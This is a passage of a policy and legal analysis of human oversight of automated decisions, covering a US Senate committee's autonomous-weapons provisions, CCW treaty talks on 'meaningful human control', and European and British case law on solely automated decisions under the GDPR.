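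That last condition is nearly circular. Suppose engineers are choosing between two missiles. One has a radio link that lets the operator cancel the attack, and the other is cheaper and has no link. The bill appears to require a means of termination, which only the first missile has. But if the engineers build the second, the Pentagon can say that termination is not appropriate given its design. The committee probably wanted to avoid banning missiles that nobody can recall after launch, because such missiles can be useful when an enemy is jamming radio signals. It could have required the Pentagon to explain in writing why each such missile lacks a link.

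### What an inspector could check

| Subject | 2023 directive | Committee text | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow it | Personnel must exercise it | Little, without a measure of "appropriate" |
| Supervision and termination | Operators can switch functions off; only supervised weapons must let them halt an attack | Operators can supervise and terminate, where the design makes this appropriate | Whether a stop command works, but hardly whether the weapon should have had one |
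| Records | A general principle that AI should be traceable | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Whether the logs exist and are complete |
| Operators' skill | Training and procedures | Also regular tests of identifying targets manually | Dates and scores |
| Senior reviewers | Three officials at each of two reviews | One under secretary or another designee at each, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Who signed, and when |
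| Repeat reviews | After substantial changes | Also once a verification is three years old | Whether a verification has expired |
| Incidents | No central repository | Central repository for failures and near misses | Whether reports match the logs |

The records would probably make the largest difference. They must be good enough for someone to check afterwards whether an attack complied with the department's oversight policy. If an operator approved sixty targets in an hour, an inspector could calculate from the log that each took a minute on average. The inspector still couldn't say whether a minute was appropriate, but could compare it with other units' times, ask what the operator could have learned in a minute, and see how often the operator rejected a target.

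The department would also have to report to the incident repository any instance in which a system selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. The bill tells the department to follow the example of aviation safety reporting, which collects near misses so that investigators can find a fault before it kills anyone. An inspector could also compare the repository with the logs. If operators had rejected forty of a system's targets as mistaken but the repository held only two reports, the inspector could ask the unit to explain the difference.

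A strike during the US war with Iran shows why such records matter. It hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Some speculated that Claude had been involved, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker instead blamed old information in Maven, the military's targeting software, and the people who had failed to update it. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, a careful officer looking only at Maven's output might have approved the strike too. A record of the target data and its age would help investigators determine whether an officer used poor judgment or had bad information.

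The committee's text covers AI that helps to validate a lethal target or decide whether to attack it, even if a separate weapon carries out the attack. The directive's senior review applies only to weapons, so this extension would bring in the model whose recommendation an officer has ninety seconds to approve. But the exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts targeting software.

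Inspection also requires staff, and the bill gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose proposed budget this year was two-thirds smaller, according to the Arms Control Association. The department would keep the incident repository and circulate the lessons internally. Congress's defence committees would get an annual report until 2037, but the bill does not specify which figures the report must contain.

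### Where the bill is looser than the directive

The Arms Control Association describes the text as codifying the existing review process. The text keeps most of the questions reviewers must ask but drops the directive's requirement that three senior officials approve a weapon at each stage. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering could verify a weapon at both stages after consulting the Vice Chairman, and the Secretary could designate someone else to do it. The text assigns no role to the Under Secretary for Policy.

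The bill's exceptions are also broader than the directive's. Weapons exempt from the directive's senior review must still allow appropriate judgment, but weapons covered by the bill's listed exceptions are exempt from both the section's policy on oversight and its basic duties. One exception covers supervised weapons that fire at equipment to stop a sudden or massed attack. Unlike the directive, the bill does not require these weapons to be defending a particular base, vehicle or ship.

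A change in the definition could matter more. The directive treats a missile that looks for any tank of a certain model as autonomous. The bill says a weapon is not autonomous merely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a "target class" that an operator designated before launch. If "T-72 tanks" is a target class, the statute might not cover the missile. The exemption may apply only to the last part of a flight, as "terminal guidance" suggests, but the bill doesn't define the term. A separate exception for terminal guidance is stricter. It requires that a person has designated the individual target and that the weapon does not choose among several. The two provisions are hard to reconcile, so whoever applies the statute will have to choose between them.

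The bill also states that nothing in it prevents the rapid deployment of AI capabilities in a "national security crisis", conflict or war. Unlike the directive's waiver, which the Deputy Secretary has to grant, this clause does not specify who must invoke it or report its use. The Pentagon could cite it when the rest of the section would matter most.

These provisions would not repeal the directive, so its stricter parts could remain in force alongside the statute. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time. If it relaxed the directive to match the bill, the new law would have weakened the reviews in some respects.

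### The rival bills

Several Democrats introduced bills in the weeks around the committee's vote. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's section largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the main text.

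Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), set out to "establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force" by autonomous weapons. The phrase associated with his amendment to the defence bill is "ultimate human responsibility", which the committee defines as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". This means understanding the situation the weapon operates in, being able to supervise and stop it, and ensuring that it complies with the law. The definition is more helpful than the two levels of risk because it describes what a person should know and do. But it again requires the ability to supervise and stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a missile that nobody can recall could still meet the definition.

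O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's amendment would effectively override Trump's order to update the directive. It would do so only by preventing the Pentagon from dropping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its obligations without going back to Congress. The Pentagon would still decide, weapon by weapon, what the phrase requires, and courts would be as reluctant to question those decisions as they are now.

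U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* proposed design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. This would reduce the advantage of classifying a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous. The committee's section covers lethal autonomous weapons and targeting AI, so a weapon's classification still matters under that section.

Senator Elissa Slotkin also introduced a proposal. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The committee does prohibit some uses of AI to monitor people in the United States, which was the other concern in the Anthropic dispute. But another clause limits the section's requirements to lethal weapons and lethal targeting, so one could argue that the section doesn't cover ordinary surveillance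 software.

### The ban on nuclear launch decisions

The committee wrote one prohibition in much firmer language. The Secretary may not use autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute provides otherwise. Four members of Congress, from both parties, had sought a similar ban in 2023.

The defence act for fiscal 2025 had already declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Someone still has to judge whether a particular use of AI "compromises" a safeguard. Under the proposed ban, an inspector with access to the launch procedures could instead check something narrower, whether a program can start a launch by itself.

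The committee's ban on lethal autonomous weapons has similar wording but a different effect. It forbids an autonomous weapon from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials who consider a commander's launch order sufficient judgment can comply without changing what they do. Legislators had an easier job with nuclear weapons because they largely agree that a person must make the decision, and no one has an existing practice of automatic launches to protect.

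Even the nuclear ban leaves unclear how far a person may rely on AI. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it was to be real and recommend a response. If the President had a few minutes to act and followed the recommendation, a person would have made the decision, but mostly on the system's evidence. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would have gone further by banning the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

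### Where the defence bill stands

On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill containing the section on human judgment, in a procedural vote of 50 to 46, because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Kelly had voted against the bill in committee, citing its cost and the war, even though it contained his amendment.

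The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but planned to attach a disputed voter identification law before sending it to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House text separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*). The two chambers would have to agree on one text before either approach could become law.

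The bill was still pending on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in it. By early December, there was no public sign that Congress had enacted the bill or agreed on a compromise. Until Congress enacts the bill, the Pentagon has no statutory duty to keep the targeting records or incident repository the committee proposed.

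## Treaty talks on meaningful human control

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a text, whereas the Senate committee could outvote its dissenting members. A phrase can last in CCW talks only if it suits governments with opposed aims, as "meaningful human control" did for years.

### Where the phrase came from

In April 2013 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, criticised the British government for promising that its weapons would always be under human control without explaining what such control involved. The organisation called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, and the phrase soon became common in the talks.

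Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They started from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise enough control. "Meaningful" stood for whatever else was needed, and the talks were supposed to work out what that was.

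The word "meaningful" was hard to oppose because doing so implied accepting meaningless control. Campaigners for a ban could take the phrase to outlaw any weapon that picks its own targets. A government with automatic guns on its warships could reply that it already had meaningful control because a sailor switches them on and off. Article 36's later paper, *Target profiles* (2020), was more specific. It proposed banning systems that target people and requiring users to control the time, duration and location of any use.

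### Constructive ambiguity and consensus

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately unclear wording that lets parties agree on a text while still disagreeing about a sensitive point. The usual example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which in 1967 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel could read the English text as meaning some of the territories, while Arab governments could read it as meaning all of them, as the French version suggested. Unlike the resolution's wording, "meaningful human control" is mainly vague, but it is also ambiguous about whether a person must control each attack or only the weapon's general use.

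A consensus rule makes vague wording more attractive. Suppose ten states would let an autonomous weapon search for targets for at most an hour, and an eleventh rejects any limit. The ten could adopt the one-hour limit by majority vote, but under consensus they must drop it, end the talks without an agreed text, or write "appropriate duration", which the eleventh state can interpret as no limit.

Negotiators can also delete a passage when they cannot agree on vague wording for it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting on 3 September, records the removal of a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had, so he removed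 the paragraph. Another United Nations transcript shows that he removed "adequate" from a different passage because delegations found it ambiguous. Negotiators therefore sometimes object to vague words, at least in clauses they would rather not have.

### The competing phrases

The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in the Pentagon's directive. Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to the paper, this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all military uses of AI, and for "appropriate human-machine interaction". It has no separate test for weapons.

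The expert group's drafts combined these vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, reports that Pakistan explained the two nouns in 2025. Pakistan described judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, and control as being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

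| Wording | Main supporters | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Article 36, the ICRC, many states that want a treaty | How much control, and over what |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States | Whether anyone can intervene after launch |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | Whether involvement includes any power to decide |
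| "Appropriate human-machine interaction" | NATO | Almost everything about the person's role |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States ready to negotiate on the 2025 draft | Which contexts call for more or less |
| Human control in forms that each state chooses | Russia | The entire content of the duty |

### What the draft would have required

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 explained the phrase in more detail than the American directive explains "appropriate". Under the draft, states should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects. To do this, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through machine learning during the mission, without human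 intervention.

These measures identify what a commander has to decide but give no figures. In the earlier example of drones hunting scattered tanks, even a commander who allowed a twenty-minute search of 314 square kilometres would have limited both area and time. The draft's provision on intervention is also weaker than it appears. States should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a missile that nobody can recall might comply if it self-destructs after ten minutes.

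Most of these measures used "should", but the draft used firmer language to prohibit any use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as required by humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight and protects civilians.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two more limits. The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people. The second would restore an earlier restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. Both limits are closer to rules than to standards, because an inspector could check a weapon's list of targets for people and buses without deciding what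 is "appropriate".

### Growing support and a shrinking text

At the September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions in 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The resolutions don't bind states, and most of the governments that voted for them don't have the largest arsenals.

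The expert group met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September, when it adopted its final report by consensus. On the day before adoption, Switzerland had called the draft then on the table a minimum and warned against diluting it further. Delegations then cut more of it. 한겨레21 compared the final report with the chair's June draft and found that these provisions had gone:

- the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit;
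- the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- the rule against significant changes to a weapon's targets or mission without human approval;
- the limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

Israel argued that humanitarian law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available, and does not make a weapon's legality depend on foreseeing its effects. The United States considered the draft's ban on unforeseeable effects redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria answered that the ban had long been in the draft without objection and only restated existing law. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, said the United States and Russia had also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

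The central phrase changed too, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" can describe both nouns in the first version but only "judgment" in the second, so a state might argue that software can exercise the control. Pakistan and Portugal opposed the new order for this reason, and Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for "human" to apply to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the change on the grounds that the surrounding text made clear that people exercise the control. If Greece is right, the new order makes little legal difference, but a government that wants to dispute the point could still cite it.

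The report's description of the weapons it covers may matter as much as its phrase about control. It applies to any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator stepping in. In den Bosch stated for the record that a weapon falls outside this description if personnel have chosen a particular group of targets, such as one formation, but is covered if they have chosen a class and the system picks among its members. On that reading, a missile that looks for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, as it is under the Pentagon's directive. Aurel Sari noted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of such a weapon merely because they could feed it data. It is unclear whether the states that accepted the wording intended this.

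### The Review Conference

In October 2026 an Ireland-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain did not join the group.

A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the Review Conference that November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed over the last two days. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions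 and restrictions was gone. The final mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be binding.

### A shared minimum or a hidden disagreement

Supporters of the process can point to progress. When Article 36 proposed its phrase, states had no common text on autonomous weapons. By September 2026, even the United States and Russia had joined a consensus on control and human judgment as a means of complying with the law. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the report weaker than the progress made in the talks but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

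But governments interpreted the words they accepted very differently. Hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye said for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that can decide for itself what control requires commits to very little by agreeing that control is necessary.

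The deletions support this second reading. States agreed while the text stayed general, but agreed less when it dealt with the number of attacks or the records needed to reconstruct a strike. Still, vague wording probably did not cause most of the delay. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules, and they would have opposed a precise draft sooner. The phrase may have done more harm by making progress seem likely enough that other states kept negotiating in a forum where their opponents had a veto.

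After parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to only modest limits on landmines in 1996, states that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW and signed it in Ottawa the next year. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much more precise than a CCW text, but it might not bind the states most likely to use them.

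### A floor under the phrase

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted that imprecision helps states to agree and lets a standard adapt to new technology. But she argued that existing humanitarian law should set a minimum, so that nobody could interpret "meaningful human control" in a way that weakened protections civilians already have.

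Three duties form the core of that minimum. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Suppose an operator watches a drone's entire flight and can stop it at any time, but neither the operator nor the drone can tell a troop carrier from a school bus. Even if some people called this control meaningful, on Crootof's approach it could not excuse an attack that violates the duty to distinguish.

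The floor would prevent a new standard from becoming a loophole, but it would not settle how much control to require above the legal minimum. Russia could accept it and still say that existing law is enough. States also disagree about where the floor is, as Israel and Austria did in September over whether the law already requires attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects.

### A vague treaty term without an interpreter

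Even if states adopted a binding protocol, the CCW has no court or agency that could rule on what "context-appropriate" means. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and joining the CCW does not count as acceptance. An international criminal court might consider human control when it tries someone for an unlawful attack, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined the permanent one, the International Criminal Court.

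Each government would therefore interpret the term for its own forces, through its military lawyers and weapons reviews. Other governments could protest but could not impose their own reading. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Under the general law of treaties, how parties apply a treaty can also help show what it means. States that build and use autonomous weapons would produce most of that practice, so their interpretation could gradually become the normal one, much as employers' grievance procedures shaped what American judges accepted as compliance.

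The Ottawa treaty has no court of its own either, but it bans anti-personnel mines outright, so a photograph of a newly laid mine is strong evidence of a breach if the country that laid it is a party to the treaty. A photograph of a drone strike would not show how long the drone had searched, what its commander knew or whether anyone could have stopped it. Outsiders would need the weapon's records to judge whether human control had been "context-appropriate", but the provisions states removed in September included the requirement that weapons be traceable.

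## European courts and the ban on solely automated decisions

The GDPR has a court to interpret it and national regulators that can fine companies, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons under the CCW would have no court. Since the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the court and regulators have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being "based solely on automated processing".

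### Article 22 and its loophole

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may leave such a decision to software only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

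An employee can therefore take part before or after the decision. Involvement beforehand may keep the decision outside Article 22 altogether. An employee intervenes afterwards when software has made the decision and the person affected has objected. According to Verfassungsblog, it is unclear what makes this later intervention legitimate, since an employee can be present without having much power to correct anything.

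The loophole is in the requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. Lawyers had long worried about that word, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Suppose a bank's software refuses 500 loan applications a day and the bank hires a clerk to confirm each refusal. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has less than a minute per file. If the clerk's click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't require the bank to obtain consent or legal authorisation, or to reconsider any refusal. The bank may also not have to give applicants "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR guarantees only for decisions under Article 22. Applicants could then be worse off than if the bank had openly automated its refusals and offered the safeguards.

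### The regulators' test

The EU's national data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in joint guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a "token gesture". The authorities also asked organisations to record how far people are involved in decisions and at what stage.

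An inspector can check parts of this test. Software permissions show whether the clerk can reverse a refusal, training records give some idea of competence, and access logs show which documents the clerk opened. But the guidelines set no minimum review time, so a bank could give a well-trained clerk full authority and still allow less than a minute per file. The clerk's competence may also fade after the inspection. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers keep their expertise through practice, and that software now does the work that used to give them that practice.

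The guidelines don't bind courts, but they gave workers an argument to try there.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Drivers in Britain and Portugal made that argument after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity. It said a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was human involvement.

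The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a passage quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Nobody at Uber had had personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Uber had also told the court little about its reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company had treated the deactivations as final.

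This doesn't prove that the reviewers were idle. A fraud analyst can study trip records carefully without phoning the driver, and a call may add little if the records are clear. But a driver accused of taking needless detours may know about a closed road that the records don't show, so a reviewer who never asks may miss relevant evidence. The Court of Appeal found Uber's description of its procedure insufficient. Only Uber could show what its staff had done, and it could have produced logs of the files they opened, the time they spent and the number of flagged drivers they cleared.

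In a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys, as WageIndicator reports. The parties disagreed in part about whether these processes significantly affected drivers. A system that regularly gives a driver fewer journeys can reduce that driver's income, even if losing a single journey hardly matters. The Court of Appeal treated all three processes as automated decisions under Article 22. In a third judgment, it reached similar conclusions about Uber's systems for assigning rides and setting prices.

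The court also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The drivers in all three cases mainly wanted information. Winning the argument about "solely" gave them a right to an explanation rather than their accounts back.

### When the score is the decision

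The Amsterdam rulings dealt with companies that both ran the software and employed the reviewers. In consumer credit, one company often calculates a score and another makes the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

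The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. The court divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

On the first condition, the Court noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and that, under its preamble, a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the word was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The second condition was met because SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. On the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant even though the bank sends the refusal. The Court therefore held that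 calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court supported this reading by pointing out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have that duty, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores, so it couldn't give applicants the explanation they had a right to.

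The Court also interpreted the ambiguous "right not to be subject to" a decision as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, rather than a right to object that each person has to exercise. This helps people who don't know that software decided their case and so wouldn't think to object.

A bank can no longer make a credit score lawful just by having a clerk sign the refusals. The clerk's review helps only if it makes the bank rely less on the score. The Court left open the harder question of how much human involvement is enough. It treated the scoring itself, which involved no person, as the decision, so it did not have to examine a bank employee's review.

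"Draws strongly" is also vague. If a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores, that plainly fits the German finding of "almost all cases". If it refuses 120 of them, a court would have to decide whether 60% is enough, and might want to know how often the bank refuses applicants with good scores. Even a high refusal rate does not prove that an employee relied on the score, because a careful employee might study income and debts independently and still agree with an accurate score 98% of the time. To establish reliance, an inspector would need to know what the employee would have done with the same file and a different score.

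SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not decisive on its own. This may be true, but lenders have an incentive to say so however their staff use the score.

The reasoning may also apply less easily to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another uses it, and a bank that does both can explain its own method. The Court's wide definition of "decision" would still help an applicant argue that an internal score had determined the outcome before any employee saw the file.

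The remedy is also awkward, because if SCHUFA makes the decision, it may have to provide the human intervention. Its employee could correct a wrong entry or recalculate the score, but couldn't approve the loan. Michalsons explains that the German court also still had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring. The court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

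### What a company must explain

The Court returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that the score would have passed if the company had not recorded three recent changes of address. The company cannot meet the requirement just by handing over a complex formula. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court,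 which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

An explanation can indirectly show that a review was superficial. If the three changes of address belonged to someone else with the same name, the customer can ask why the reviewer didn't notice. But the judgment concerns the logic of the automated assessment, so it doesn't require a company to disclose how long a reviewer spent on a file or how often reviewers overrule the software.

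People who suspect a sham review may therefore need information about the process to prove that the decision was solely automated, but the strongest right to that information applies only to solely automated decisions. The general right to a copy of one's personal data helps somewhat, because it applies whether or not a person was involved in the decision.

### Fines, proof and remedies

Few cases on automated decisions were published in the GDPR's early years. In 2022 Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, collected more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents from across Europe. Their collection shows that regulators were applying Article 22, but it does not measure how often organisations breach it, since many complaints end without a published decision.

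Most fines were modest. Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for failing to explain why its software had rejected a credit card application. Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €5 million in 2024 for several breaches, including its automated treatment of riders.

The Dutch regulator then fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Only Meta's €1.2 billion GDPR fine had been larger. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers because of suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions, and the regulator did not publish the amount for each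 breach. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%.

Uber has appealed. It said that temporary suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the courts accept the regulator's findings, the case will show that a company can face a very large fine for cutting off a driver's income without any human review. It may not clarify what counts as a meaningful review, because the regulator's complaint was that nobody reviewed the decisions at all.

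The case also took six years. A human rights association representing more than 170 drivers complained to the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the complaint passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Uber had stopped the practice by the time it was fined. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation must claim it separately.

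The side that has to prove whether a human review was real will often lose, because employers and lenders keep the records and may keep very few. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice repeated that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's basic principles, which include lawfulness and fairness. The Court was not ruling specifically on human review, but its statement is consistent with the Amsterdam judgment, in which Uber lost because it had not adequately shown what its reviewers contributed. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore has good reason to record what its reviewers do.

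The drivers' remedies varied widely. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of British drivers within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber did not appear in that case, so the court tested no evidence about human review. The drivers who won on appeal in 2023 were entitled to information, and two of them had to go back to court to get it. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The €584,000 equals 146 days of delay at that daily rate.

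### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has adopted the regulators' answer in statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. A British lender that follows a credit score almost automatically would therefore have trouble arguing that its clerk's involvement was meaningful, even though British courts are not bound by SCHUFA.

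The same act made automated decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention.

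This reduces the incentive to invent a reviewer. The bank with 500 refusals a day could admit that its software decides and offer a review to anyone who asks. If 5% of refused applicants asked, the clerk would have 25 files a day and about 19 minutes for each, instead of less than one. Those applicants would probably get a better review than if the clerk had to check every file. The other 475 would get no review, and some of them may have stronger cases but not know that they can object, or not have time to.

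The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published its draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand a system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. The system's designers do not count as reviewers, because they did their work before any real decision arose and could not influence a particular outcome.

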